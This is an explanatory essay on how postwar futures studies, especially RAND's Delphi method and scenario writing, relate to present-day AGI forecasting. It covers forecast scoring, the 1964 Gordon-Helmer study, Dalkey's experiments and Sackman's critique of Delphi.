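# What postwar futures studies bequeathed to AI forecasting

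## What were postwar futures studies, and who forecasts AI now?

Futures studies, also called futures research or futurology, is the organised study of long-range social and technological change. It developed after 1945. Its practitioners questioned panels of experts, wrote scenarios (detailed accounts of one way the future could unfold), played games and built computer models, mostly for governments and large companies that had to plan decades ahead. Several of their best-known methods came from the RAND Corporation in Santa Monica, California, a research institute that initially worked for the US Air Force.

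A different set of people now tries to forecast artificial intelligence, especially the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI usually means AI that performs at or above human level across most cognitive work. Like the postwar futurists, these forecasters question experts, write scenarios and play games. Despite this resemblance, it is hard to establish how much they owe to the older field.

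### From the Air Force to the institutes

The Second World War produced new disciplines such as operations research and systems analysis, and the Cold War created demand for them. According to Rejeski and Olson's *Has Futurism Failed?*, military planners were considering weapons that would take so long to develop that someone had to estimate what an enemy could do decades later. The Air Force set up RAND (short for research and development) partly to meet that need. Herman Kahn, one of its early staff, wrote scenarios of thermonuclear war to expose planners' assumptions. Olaf Helmer worked on Delphi, a method in which experts answer questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The Institute for the Future's *Our Future History* dates this work to the late 1950s. In 1964 Helmer and Theodore Gordon published a Delphi study of the long-range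 future, whose topics included scientific breakthroughs, space exploration and weapons.

The people who had developed these methods then left and kept using them elsewhere. According to Rejeski and Olson, they believed that techniques made for defence could serve society more broadly. Kahn founded the Hudson Institute outside New York. Helmer, Gordon and three others founded the Institute for the Future in Middletown, Connecticut, in 1968; it later moved to California. The Futures Group, also in Connecticut, followed.

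Conditions in the 1960s favoured futures studies. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had made Americans anxious about falling behind a rival that planned. Economists hoped to engineer unbroken prosperity and sociologists to remove the causes of poverty, so a science of the future did not sound absurd. The World Future Society opened in 1966. The journal *Futures* followed in 1968 and *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* in 1969, the year the University of Massachusetts started a doctoral programme. Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* became a best-seller in 1970. By 1975 the Congressional Research Service, which supplies analysis to the US Congress, had a Futures Research Group of five analysts.

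Members of this field disagreed about what they were doing. Many thought they were predicting the future with the tools of science. The French writer Bertrand de Jouvenel held that nobody can know the future, only conjecture about it, and that the work is therefore an art. This disagreement affects how the work can be judged. When a panel names a year for an invention, people can later check whether it was right. A scenario writer who disclaims prediction makes a different kind of claim, and it is much less clear what would make it wrong.

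Futures studies began to lose intellectual standing in the 1970s. Some of the damage had been done earlier, when RAND analysts who joined Robert McNamara's Defense Department in the early 1960s oversold their techniques, which then worked less well on American cities than on weapons. Forecasts also contradicted one another. Kahn expected rapid worldwide growth, while *The Limits to Growth*, the 1972 report to the Club of Rome, a group of industrialists and scientists, projected a probable sudden decline in population and industry within a century if existing trends continued. Automation did not produce the leisure society that the sociologist Daniel Bell and others had expected. The 1973 oil crisis weakened confidence in conventional economic projections generally.

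Futures studies kept its audiences and budgets longer than its reputation. Rejeski and Olson date the field's American peak to 1980, when the World Future Society drew record attendance and President Carter's administration published *The Global 2000 Report*, which sold 1.5 million copies. Ronald Reagan's election that year brought in people who saw little value in public planning. The Futures Research Group closed in the early 1980s, and Congress shut its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. Kahn and many others of the field's first generation also died.

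This account is sympathetic and relies on political explanations. It gives examples of failed prophecies but no tally of hits and misses. The critics themselves may have argued this way, since a field can lose its reputation without anybody measuring how wrong it was. The decline was also largely American. Norway, Germany and Britain started national foresight exercises (structured work on possible futures, meant to inform decisions) after the Cold War, and in 2009 a Japanese government institute put its ninth Delphi survey to 2,900 experts.

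### Today's forecasters

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review, found most of the current literature on blogs, forums and forecasting websites, with rather little of it in academic journals. A handful of organisations produce much of what people quote:

- AI Impacts surveys AI researchers about when machines will reach given levels of ability.
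- Metaculus runs a website on which anyone can forecast set questions, and publishes the combined forecast of its users.
- The Forecasting Research Institute runs forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities on the same questions and receive scores when the answers are known, and also a standing panel of AI experts.
- Epoch AI gathers data on computing power, costs and test results, and builds models that project them forward.
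- The AI Futures Project writes scenarios, of which the best known is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025.
- The RAND Forecasting Initiative, now closed, collected forecasts from a large crowd on policy questions for the US government.

Their dates are hard to compare because the questions define the target differently. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The survey's median date for the full automation of labour was 2116, although the two events might seem nearly the same. Metaculus's combined forecast for AGI stood at about 2033 in early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues consider its target lower than many common definitions of AGI. The 14-year gap between 2033 and 2047 may therefore reflect what people were asked as much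 as what they believe.

### How a forecast gets a score

A forecast can't count for or against its author until somebody decides whether the event happened. Forecasters call that decision resolution, and good practice is to fix the criteria for it beforehand. "When will AI reach human level?" is too vague to resolve clearly, so a platform has to replace it with a question that a stranger could check, such as "Will an AI system score above 90% on a named test by a named date?" Sarma and colleagues point out that the checkable target is narrower than the idea behind it and easier to reach, which probably makes the platforms' dates earlier than those from surveys with broader definitions.

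Once a question has resolved, the usual measure is the Brier score, which takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier. Let p be the probability that the forecaster gave, and let o be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score is (p − o)², averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 every time, so anyone can reach 0.25 without knowing anything. (Some scorers add up the squared errors for "yes" and for "no", which doubles all these figures.)

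Suppose a forecaster says 0.8 on a hundred questions and 80 of the events happen. The average score is 0.16, comfortably better than the constant 0.5. If only 65 of them happen, the average is exactly 0.25, and the forecaster might as well have said 0.5 throughout. Below 65, the confidence does harm. More generally, when events to which a forecaster assigns probability p turn out to happen with frequency q, the average score on them is

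(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term is zero when the stated probability matches the frequency, which is called calibration. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Overconfident forecasters are poorly calibrated because their probabilities are more extreme, or their date ranges narrower, than the record supports. Someone who is sure that AGI is a century away can be as overconfident as someone who is sure it will arrive next year.

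A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If half the events in a set happen, someone who gives each a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25. Someone who sorts the same events into a likely half and an unlikely half, gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and is calibrated on both gets 0.09. The lower score reflects the second forecaster's greater knowledge, which a check of calibration alone would miss.

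None of this yet works for AGI itself. Some old predictions have plainly failed because their dates have passed, but most had vague targets, and nobody tracked them systematically. The forecasts that matter to policy now are still unresolved. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend forecasting tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with a running record of who does well. This is sensible, but skill at predicting next year's test results may not carry over to predicting an unprecedented event decades away, as they acknowledge.

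### Three kinds of inheritance

A claim that AI forecasting "comes from" postwar futures studies can mean three quite different things, and each needs its own evidence.

Documented descent requires a recorded link through the same people, the same institution continuing the same work, or a citation. The Institute for the Future clearly meets this standard because Helmer brought Delphi there.

Borrowing under a new name means taking a procedure from the old field and dropping the label. It is harder to prove, because the match in details has to be closer than two sensible people working on the same problem would produce by chance, and the borrower must have had some way to learn of the method.

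Independent reinvention means that people arrived at a similar procedure from a different starting point. The best evidence for it is a separate origin that can be traced. Missing citations are weaker evidence because people often forget where they learned things, so a conclusion of reinvention based only on missing citations has to stay provisional.

We can infer little from surface similarities between methods. The Forecasting Research Institute questions the same experts repeatedly, as Delphi's organisers did, but it does so to track how their beliefs change over time. Delphi's organisers sent the answers back so that panellists would reconsider them, and opinions usually converged.

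RAND is a good test case for whether today's forecasting descends from postwar futures studies, because the same institution has worked on both and it is easy to assume that one led to the other. RAND still describes Delphi and scenario analysis as the start of its work on the long-range future. In February 2024 it took on an existing crowd-forecasting programme called INFER, and in September it launched the platform as the RAND Forecasting Initiative. In the announcement, RAND (2024) said the initiative was "building on RAND's 75-year legacy" of analysis. In its year-end review, RAND (2024) said it aimed to lead the world in crowdsourced forecasting on US government policy questions.

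The programme's documented origins are outside RAND. It began as Foretell at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and became INFER at ARLIS, a University of Maryland laboratory, before RAND had any part in it. The company Cultivate Labs built and operated the platform.

INFER still had similarities to Delphi. Participants appeared under usernames they chose and gave reasons for their forecasts. RAND counts 183,752 written rationales alongside 200,901 forecasts from 3,433 people. But the purpose was different. Helmer counted a Delphi exercise a success if it brought the experts closer to agreement or made clear why they still disagreed. RAND's *About INFER* says the programme's goals include building a track record and giving forecasters feedback on their performance. The platform published 409 questions and scored 298 of them. Its leaderboards rank people by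 relative Brier score, which compares each forecaster with others on the same questions so that nobody gains by choosing easy ones.

The evidence suggests little connection between this platform and Delphi beyond the RAND name. Sarma and colleagues trace crowd forecasting in general to the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on skilled amateur forecasters. Any influence from Delphi would then depend on whether the people who ran the early tournaments had learned from it, which RAND's history cannot show. RAND, the platform's new owner, was still promoting it in a brochure the year after the launch (RAND, 2025), but has since ended the programme and left a read-only archive of the questions, outcomes and standings.

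In their current work on AGI, RAND researchers do not claim the inheritance from postwar futures studies either. Sarma and colleagues begin their history of AI forecasting with Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence. They mention Delphi later, as a technique that researchers applied to AI in at least 13 studies between 2014 and 2024, but they do not mention that it started at RAND. Large language models drafted most of the text under the researchers' direction, so the omission is poor evidence of what anyone at RAND remembers. The 13 studies are clearer evidence of the inheritance because they use Delphi by name.

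A second RAND publication from the same year, *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, treats the two traditions as separate crafts. In it, Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) advise US intelligence analysts to supplement their existing scenario planning with probability forecasting.

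## How did the Delphi method work, and what did its first public study predict?

A Delphi exercise replaces a committee meeting with rounds of anonymous questionnaires. After the last round, the organiser reports the final answers as the group's opinion, although its members have never met.

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) traced the procedure to Dalkey's work with Olaf Helmer at RAND in 1953, some years before the date given by the Institute for the Future. RAND researchers had already tried to improve group predictions through better statistics. Dalkey and Helmer added repeated rounds with a controlled summary between them. Dalkey thought the name "Delphi" somewhat misleading because he saw little in the method that was oracular.

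### What was wrong with meetings

Psychologists had found several faults in face-to-face discussion, and Dalkey matched each feature of Delphi to one of them. The person who talks most has a large influence on a group, though talkative people are not noticeably better informed. Anonymity weakens that influence. Much of what people say in committees serves their own interests or the group's and does little to solve the problem. Dalkey called this noise, and the organiser's written summary leaves most of it out.

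The remaining fault was pressure to conform, which can badly distort an individual's judgement. Delphi's organisers therefore did not require the panel to agree. They took the median, the answer with half the panel on either side of it, so a panellist who refused to move still counted towards the result. They usually also reported the lower and upper quartiles, which bound the middle half of the answers. The distance between the quartiles is a simple measure of how much the panel still disagrees.

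A short mathematical argument supports using the median. If the true value is higher than the median, everyone who answered at or below the median is at least as far from the truth as the median is, and they make up at least half the panel. The same reasoning applies if the true value is lower. So the median is always at least as close to the truth as half the panel, and if the truth lies within the range of answers, the median is usually closer to it than more than half the panel.

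Dalkey called this a very weak statement. It is a good reason to prefer the median to one expert picked at random when nobody can tell which expert is best, but the median can still be far from the truth, because a panel pools its members' misinformation along with their knowledge.

### Judgement in place of theory

In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) argued that governments were already relying on guesses about the distant future. Decisions about schools, cities and weapons commit a country for decades, and no theory could tell planners what the world would be like by then. Since planners could not avoid intuition, Gordon and Helmer reasoned, they should at least collect it systematically from people who knew the subject. They regarded this as a stopgap until there was a satisfactory predictive theory, and they hoped that pressing experts for their reasons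 might help produce one.

Helmer had worked on the same problem with Nicholas Rescher in a 1959 paper, *On the Epistemology of the Inexact Sciences*, and the 1964 study takes its description of Delphi from that paper. In the passage that Gordon and Helmer quote, feedback helps because experts read one another's reasons. An expert may then notice a consideration he had missed, or give more weight to one he had dismissed too quickly. On this account, opinions should converge because the panellists learn from one another. They could also converge because people dislike being far from the majority, and a reader can't tell from the numbers alone which has happened.

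### The 1964 study

Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Thirty-five were RAND staff and seven were RAND consultants, so slightly more than half had ties to the institution running the study. The respondents were mainly engineers, physical scientists and mathematicians, but they also included nine social scientists and five writers. Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Bertrand de Jouvenel took part, though de Jouvenel believed that nobody can know the future.

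The respondents formed six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and an average of 14.5 people per panel returned each one.

That average does not show how much panel membership changed. The automation panel, the one most relevant to AI, returned 10, 10, 15 and 19 questionnaires in its four rounds. The published participation figures imply that 26 people took part in this panel, that only four of them answered every questionnaire, and that 11 answered just one. Some of the shifts in the panel's opinion between rounds may therefore have come from new people joining. Gordon and Helmer listed unstable membership first among the study's defects, and suggested that future organisers give panellists some form of contract.

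### One forecast through four rounds

The organisers had a lot to do, as the history of one item shows. In the opening round, Gordon and Helmer asked the science panel to name inventions and discoveries that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. They condensed the replies into 49 items, one of which was the popular use of drugs to control personality.

In the second round, panellists divided their probability for each item among a series of periods, with "never" as an option. The organisers then calculated the year by which each panellist gave the item an even chance of having happened. For the personality drugs, the median and upper quartile were both 2050, and the lower quartile was 1984.

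For the third round, the organisers reworded the item because they suspected that panellists had interpreted it in different ways. It now referred to widespread and socially accepted use of non-narcotic drugs that produced specific psychological reactions. The organisers also asked panellists with unusually early or late dates to explain their reasons. The median date fell to 2000, with quartiles of 1980 and 2033.

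In the last round, the panel read that most members expected the drugs by 2000, but that a minority thought they would take 50 years or more because research had barely begun and public hostility would cause delays. The organisers had changed the wording again, to cover drugs that change "personality characteristics". The median forecast was now 1983, and the quartiles were 1980 and 2000.

The panel's forecast moved 67 years closer in about four months. The median moved earlier even though the only argument against the majority that the panel saw in the last round favoured a later date. Gordon and Helmer conjectured that sharper wording had helped to narrow the range, and they were even less sure why the median had moved.

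After the second round, the organisers judged that the panel had reached a reasonable consensus on ten of the 49 items. They used their own discretion to choose 17 of the other 39 for further questions. They also selected and worded the items, and condensed the reasons the experts gave for their forecasts.

Across the four panels whose questions allowed a comparison, the gap between the quartiles typically shrank to five-eighths of its original size. The gap that remained grew with distance. If the median date for an event was x years away, the middle half of the panel's answers ran, on average, from about

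2x/3 to 5x/3 years away.

For an event expected in 2000, this means roughly 1988 to 2024. Gordon and Helmer also asked panellists for the year by which they were 90% confident an event would have happened. That year was typically 1.8 times as far off as the year they gave for an even chance. A panellist who gave an event an even chance of happening by 1984 would typically be 90% confident that it would happen by about 2000.

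The war panel had to give probabilities instead of dates. Its median estimate of the chance of another major war within ten years was 10%. No such war came, so the forecast has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but one question isn't enough to tell good judgement from luck.

### What the panels expected of machines

In *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, a short retrospective for RAND, Bauman (2020) counted many of the 1964 predictions as successes, including automatic translation. She checked whether the predicted developments had happened at all, but seldom whether they had happened on time. The date matters a great deal to planners, and most of the panels had spent their rounds trying to settle it.

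The table below gives the forecasts closest to AI. Gordon and Helmer listed the automation panel's items in order of median date, so where an item has no stated date, the table gives a range based on the dated items before and after it.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic translation with correct grammar | Between 1974 and 1979 | Decades late. Good general-purpose translation reached the public in the 2000s and 2010s. |
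| Automation of office work and services that displaces 25% of the workforce | Between 1974 and 1979 | Missed. Computers changed office work without displacing people on that scale by 1979. |
| Automated interpretation of medical symptoms | Between 1979 and 1990 | Arguable. Computers could interpret electrocardiograms by then, but doctors still made most diagnoses. |
| Widespread robot services, including household work and refuse collection | Between 1979 and 1990 | Missed. Robot vacuum cleaners reached ordinary shops only in the 2000s. |
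| A machine that understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | Missed by decades. Language models can now attempt such tests. |
| A direct link between brain and computer that extends human intelligence | 2010 (automation panel); 2020 (science panel) | Not achieved. Experimental implants let some paralysed people control computers, which is a narrower ability. |

Where the outcome is clear, the panels predicted developments too early. But six items chosen for their subject can't show how accurate the whole study was, and the population panel expected change too late. It deliberately forecast slower growth than a simple projection of past trends would give. Its median forecast for 2100 was about eight billion people, which, as Bauman points out, the world had nearly reached by 2020.

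Bauman's brief review does not score the study carefully. For example, she credits a panellist with the idea that control of gravity could lift enemy troops off the ground, but Gordon and Helmer had added that use themselves, in a column of military applications they labelled as their own extrapolation.

The IQ machine is the most instructive of the six because the question changed so much. The organisers first asked when computers would become the most significant intelligence on earth, and at least a quarter of the answers were "never". They then asked when a machine would be able to comprehend IQ tests and score above 150. The median answer was 1995, with quartiles of 1985 and 2025. Before the last round, they explained that "comprehend" meant only that the machine could respond to questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. The median then moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984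 and 2000.

Gordon and Helmer offered this as an example of how removing ambiguity could help. Each revision made the question easier to check. But a high score on a printed test is a much smaller achievement than becoming the most significant intelligence on earth, so the panel may have been agreeing about an easier target. Sarma and colleagues suspect that the same thing happens on today's forecasting platforms.

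The automation panel also discussed what these machines would do to employment. Almost all its members thought unemployment from automation was a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheavals. The majority believed suitable measures would prevent severe disruption. The panellists rated ten measures they had proposed themselves. Creating new types of employment and retraining people who had lost their jobs received the best ratings, and a law to protect household and service jobs from automation came last.

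Gordon and Helmer were more alarmed than most of the panel. They warned that automation could leave only the most able people with work to do, and that earning a living might become a privilege. The results that had surprised them included the prospect of upheaval and the notion of treating computers as "colleagues". One respondent rejected the premise, writing that technology had no relation to the level of employment and was changing no faster than it had for a century.

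### Did another round help?

The 1964 study could not show whether feedback made forecasts more accurate, because nobody would know the answers for decades. Dalkey therefore ran a series of experiments in 1968 with questions whose answers he could look up. His subjects, mostly students at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated quantities they did not know but could reason about, such as the number of telephones in Africa in 1965. Their first answers to the same question often differed by a factor of 10,000.

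After feedback, the group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, stayed the same on 80 and moved further away on 51, so it improved in about 64% of the cases where it changed. In each of the 11 groups compared, at least as many medians improved as got worse. Dalkey concluded that the method could be presumed useful, but conceded that the improvement was not particularly impressive.

The comparison with ordinary meetings was less decisive. Two groups of five graduate students alternated between answering questions by discussion and by questionnaire. Questionnaires gave the more accurate result on 13 questions and discussions on seven, a difference too small to be statistically significant by itself. In another experiment, 23 people received feedback and then discussed the questions in small groups. This improved nine of the overall medians and worsened eight.

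Dalkey explained part of the gains by looking at who changed their answers. People who kept their original answers had, on the whole, been more accurate than those who changed. When the less accurate people moved towards the middle, they pulled the group's average towards the answers of those who hadn't changed, and so usually towards the truth. Dalkey also detected a slight tendency for people to move towards the correct answer wherever the median was, but the pull of the median was much stronger.

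Exchanging reasons was central to the case for Delphi in 1964, but in Dalkey's experiment it improved answers no more than seeing the numbers alone. One group wrote down reasons for its outlying answers and received a summary of them, while a comparison group saw only the numbers. This was one small experiment with students and almanac questions, and experts may have better reasons to share. Even so, it gives little support to the idea that Delphi panels converge because their members persuade one another.

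An obvious objection to all these experiments is that looking up a fact differs from predicting an event. Dalkey and Brown (1971), in *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, tested this by asking 151 students about economic, political and demographic events up to about six months ahead. They later found usable answers to 32 of the 40 questions. Four groups answered each question, which gave 128 medians to compare with these results from earlier almanac questions:

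| Change in the median after feedback | Almanac questions | Predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Improved | 36% | 35% |
| Stayed the same | 39% | 54% |
| Got worse | 25% | 11% |

Feedback therefore did less harm to predictions than to estimates of known facts. The size of the benefit was still small. Dalkey and Brown measured error as

|ln(median ÷ true answer)|,

which treats an answer twice too high and an answer twice too low as equally wrong. In the groups that gave a single best estimate, the average error on the predictions fell from 1.00 to 0.96. In ordinary terms, a typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after it.

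Feedback increased agreement far more than accuracy. On 29 of the 32 predictions, the ratio of error to the spread of answers rose, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey and Brown called this overconvergence. It matters because the more widely a group disagreed at the start, the larger its error tended to be, with a correlation of 0.63 for predictions and 0.39 for almanac questions.

These were students forecasting a few months ahead, so the figures can't be applied directly to experts looking decades ahead. But if the same thing happened in the 1964 panels, their final date ranges were overconfident. The range for the IQ machine certainly looks that way. Its upper quartile was 2025 in the third round and 2000 after the organisers clarified the question and the panel answered again. No machine could attempt the test until well after 2000.

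## What did early critics find wrong with Delphi?

The fullest attack on Delphi came from inside RAND. Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a review funded by the Air Force, examined about 150 Delphi studies and advised governments, companies and other institutions to stop using the conventional method until experiments had shown that it worked.

Sackman treated a Delphi questionnaire as a kind of psychological test. He judged it by the American Psychological Association's 1966 standards for tests, which required publishers to report a test's reliability (whether it gives the same result twice) and validity (whether it measures what it is supposed to measure). Delphi's organisers seldom reported either. But Sackman had not surveyed every use of the method, and he described the conclusion that most Delphi results were unreliable as "suggested, but not proven".

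### Were the experts better than anyone else?

A Delphi forecast gets its authority from the panellists' knowledge, so Sackman collected studies comparing experts with other people. In 1938 the psychologists Hadley Cantril and Douglas McGregor, in separate studies, asked a total of more than 600 people to predict social events. Neither found that professionals did significantly better than laymen. In 1950 Kaplan, Skogstad and Girshick asked 26 people 152 social and technological questions. The better-informed half scored 56% on short-term predictions and the other half 50%.

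Some of Sackman's other evidence was weaker. In a 1972 Delphi study of home communications by Michael Bedford of Bell Canada, 25 housewives gave much the same answers as 26 experts. Sackman also had his own graduate students rank the automation forecasts from RAND's 1964 study by expected date, and the typical student's ranking correlated at about 0.70 with the experts'. Laymen and experts agreed in both comparisons, but they could have been making the same mistakes. The students also answered six years later than the experts, and the order of the items, which Sackman had not randomized, may have given away part of the answer.

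Sackman sometimes understated the experts' advantage, even where researchers had checked accuracy. Professional forecasts of US gross national product from 1953 to 1963 were wrong by $10 billion on average, while repeating the previous year's increase would have been wrong by $12 billion. Sackman called these effectively the same, although the professionals' error was a sixth smaller. In a 1966 experiment by Campbell on economic indicators, the more experienced forecasters were closer in 20 comparisons, further away in ten and equally close in two. A split that uneven would happen by chance about one time in ten, so it is weak evidence for expertise.

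Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, made a milder version of this charge. Drawing on later research, they argued that experts are more useful for judging present conditions than for predicting change. Knowledge of the subject may still affect how people use feedback. They cite a 1971 experiment in which computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over successive rounds on questions from their own fields and less accurate on other questions.

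Sackman also criticised how organisers found their experts. Colleagues and their acquaintances are quicker to recruit than strangers and less likely to drop out, but a panel chosen this way tends to think alike and to have an interest in the success of its field. His worst example, from a series in *The New Yorker*, was the consulting firm Arthur D. Little's use of Delphi to help the US government set a safe limit for asbestos fibres in workplace air. Only one member of the health panel, a Dr Selikoff, had neither been a paid consultant to the asbestos industry nor received its support for his research. He asked what the point of guessing was when studies of deaths among asbestos workers had already shown the effect.

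An organiser can avoid a one-sided panel by recruiting from opposing sides and publishing the selection rules. The fault therefore belongs to careless studies, but nothing in the Delphi procedure would expose it. If everyone on a panel has the same interest, their answers will probably be similar, and a reader will see what looks like strong expert agreement. Dropouts can make this worse, as Bedford found that the people who left his study were considerably more critical of it than those who stayed.

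### Vague questions and quick answers

Delphi organisers usually described each future event in a single sentence, which panellists could interpret in very different ways. Sackman gave the example of a question about when "mass information utilities" would become commonplace. A panellist who took this to mean printed books could answer the sixteenth century, while one thinking of radio would say the 1920s and one thinking of television the 1950s. A panellist thinking of two-way computer services in the home might say the 1980s, or the twenty-first century if they had the whole industrialised world in mind.

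Sackman admitted that his invented example was extreme, but he saw the same fault in real items from the 1964 study, such as the widespread use of robot services. He compared them to the inkblots that psychologists show to patients, who describe whatever they see. He concluded that nobody could measure the accuracy of most Delphi forecasts, because the events had no definite date of occurrence.

Many studies did ask vague questions, but Delphi doesn't require them. Sackman himself gave the first moon landing as an example of an event that an impartial observer could date. Making a question more precise can narrow what it covers, though, as happened with the 1964 panel's IQ machine. Sackman wanted a detailed scenario for each item, and sometimes a whole questionnaire about one event. Organisers who did this would have to give up the long lists of forecasts that made Delphi attractive.

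The long lists also left panellists little time to think. Sackman timed himself while answering a 207-item questionnaire for Bell Canada, whose director had said it should take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, about 19 seconds per item, by reading as fast as he could and giving his first response. He told the director he had no confidence in his answers. In two earlier studies he had averaged between one and two minutes per item.

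These timings come from one critic, who wasn't trying to be thorough. But no panellist could have thought carefully about each of 207 questions in the suggested hour. A shorter questionnaire would help, and Joseph Martino, who defended Delphi's accuracy, recommended at most 25 items.

Vague questions also made it hard to decide, years later, whether the forecasts had come true. Martino reported a plan to settle this by pooling people's opinions about what had happened, a practice Sackman called "opinion validated by opinion". A second panel may share the first one's enthusiasm or interpret a loose description just as generously, so comparing the two shows, at best, whether opinions have stayed the same.

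*Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) reports a poll in which contributors to a 1969 Delphi study reviewed their predictions. They now thought the forecasts had been too optimistic, and many were thoroughly disillusioned with the project. This was only opinion, but it is more persuasive than praise would have been because they were criticising their own work.

### Did the panels really agree?

Delphi's defenders sometimes pointed to agreement between separate panels. In a 1969 study by McLoughlin, two groups of experts independently forecast the same 55 events. For events expected before 1990, the differences between the groups' median dates had a standard deviation of 3.54 years. Martino considered this highly consistent. Sackman replied that this spread left each forecast uncertain by about seven years in either direction, which is a lot for an event expected within 20 years.

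Sackman's figure is too large, because the difference between two medians contains the random error of both panels. If the panels were equally noisy, the error of each one was about

3.54 ÷ √2 = 2.5 years,

and the 95% range was about five years either way. But this only describes how far one panel's answer might differ from that of another panel like it. Both could be decades from the truth if their members shared a false assumption.

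Sackman's most serious charge was that Delphi produced agreement through group pressure. Once panellists have seen the median, he argued, they treat it as the correct answer, and even stubborn ones may give way to avoid another tedious round. He compared this to Muzafer Sherif's experiments of the 1930s, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a point of light moved. The light was fixed, but it seemed to drift because the eye had nothing to compare it with. People who made their estimates alone gave widely different figures, but after a few rounds of hearing one another's answers they converged.

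Sackman also reprinted results from McGregor's 1938 research. McGregor had asked people to estimate the US Communist Party's membership in the following year. One group of 246 answered first with no information, then again after McGregor gave them membership figures for the previous five years that were five times too high. A separate group of 376 received the correct figures.

| | No figures | Correct figures | False figures |
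|---|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the estimates | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 33,000 to 38,000 | 160,000 to 180,000 |
| Estimates from 30,000 to 40,000 | 5% | 83% | 0.8% |
| Estimates from 150,000 to 200,000 | 7% | 0.3% | 76% |
| Estimates of 1,000,000 or more | 30% | 0% | 0% |
| Average estimate | Not calculated | 35,100 | 172,000 |

When respondents had no figures, the upper quartile was ten times the lower one. The false figures reduced that ratio to 1.13 and drew 76% of respondents into a range several times too high. With correct figures the ratio was 1.15, so the misinformed group agreed slightly more closely than the well-informed one. The spread of answers alone therefore could not show which group was right.

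Sackman considered the false figures roughly equivalent to second-round feedback in a Delphi study. The comparison is loose, because McGregor's respondents received what looked like facts about the party, which they could reasonably use, while a Delphi panellist receives other people's guesses. The experiment therefore shows that a shared false premise can produce close agreement, but it doesn't show that people give in to a majority. The correct figures also helped a great deal, which supports another of Sackman's complaints, that organisers rarely gave panellists an accurate account of the present before asking about the future.

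Other researchers tested the effect of feedback more directly by giving Delphi panels invented first-round results. *The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) cited three such studies, and in all of them the average answer moved towards the invented figure. An organiser could therefore steer a panel, deliberately or by mistake, and report the result as the panel's own opinion.

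### Anonymity without responsibility

Sackman's last major complaint was that Delphi left nobody answerable for a bad forecast. The director could say he had only reported what the experts thought. Each expert could blame the others, since no reader knew who had said what. The client could say he had followed the best advice available. Sackman thought Delphi was popular partly because everyone involved risked so little.

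Protecting panellists with anonymity may not even have changed their answers much. O'Brien counted 19 studies, from 1936 to 1974, that compared anonymous questionnaires with signed ones, and 13 found no difference in the answers. Most of these studies did not use Delphi panels, however, and people may worry more about contradicting a senior colleague than about signing a survey.

An organiser can hide panellists' names from one another and still record their answers and score them later. INFER did much the same when it ranked people under usernames. Delphi's organisers could therefore have held panellists accountable while keeping the rounds anonymous, but they chose not to.

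### How Delphi's defenders replied

In 1975, *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* devoted an entire issue to responses to Sackman's report. According to OBrien, Helmer called the report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost entirely on misconception. Helmer still accepted that many criticisms of Delphi were justified, and he set out questions for further research. Another writer, Twiss, thought Sackman's conclusions lacked empirical support but could not be entirely rejected, because publication by RAND had given them some credibility.

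Sackman's opponents had some grounds to complain about how he treated the evidence. Dalkey had found that anonymous groups were more accurate than meetings, but Sackman played this down because the difference was not statistically significant. He then cited a 1970 study by Farquhar as a case in which Delphi had done very poorly against face-to-face groups, although O'Brien noted that this difference was not significant either.

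Another defence was that critics had misunderstood Delphi's purpose. Harold Linstone and Murray Turoff, who edited the 1975 collection *The Delphi Method*, regarded Delphi as a way to structure communication within a group. On that view, a study can succeed by helping people explore a hard problem together, even if its forecasts are wrong.

Sackman had anticipated this argument. He accepted that Delphi might be useful as an informal exercise, and he praised a study of international computer systems whose organisers had described it as structured brainstorming. But he objected that many other organisers published their results as serious expert forecasts. The communication defence works for informal exercises but not for studies that give planners a list of dates, because planners need to know whether the dates are reliable.

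Sackman's advice to abandon Delphi had little lasting effect. Khodyakov (2023) calls Delphi best practice for quantifying a group's opinion. He describes its goal as exploring whether a consensus exists among handpicked experts, which is more modest than trying to create one but leaves open Sackman's question of who picks the experts.

### What later experiments found

By the end of the century, researchers had run enough experiments to test some of these arguments. In a 1999 review, Rowe and Wright compared Delphi with the simplest alternative, averaging independent estimates. Delphi was more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and about the same in two. It was more accurate than ordinary meetings in five studies, less accurate in one and about the same in two, and one further study favoured different methods for different tasks.

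The score of 12 to two makes Delphi's advantage look larger than it was. Only five of the 12 favourable studies reported a significant improvement over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. In five others, Delphi was better more often than not, or better by an amount that could have been due to chance. In the remaining two, it helped only under certain conditions. In one of the unfavourable studies, the panel became less accurate on seven of eight items after feedback.

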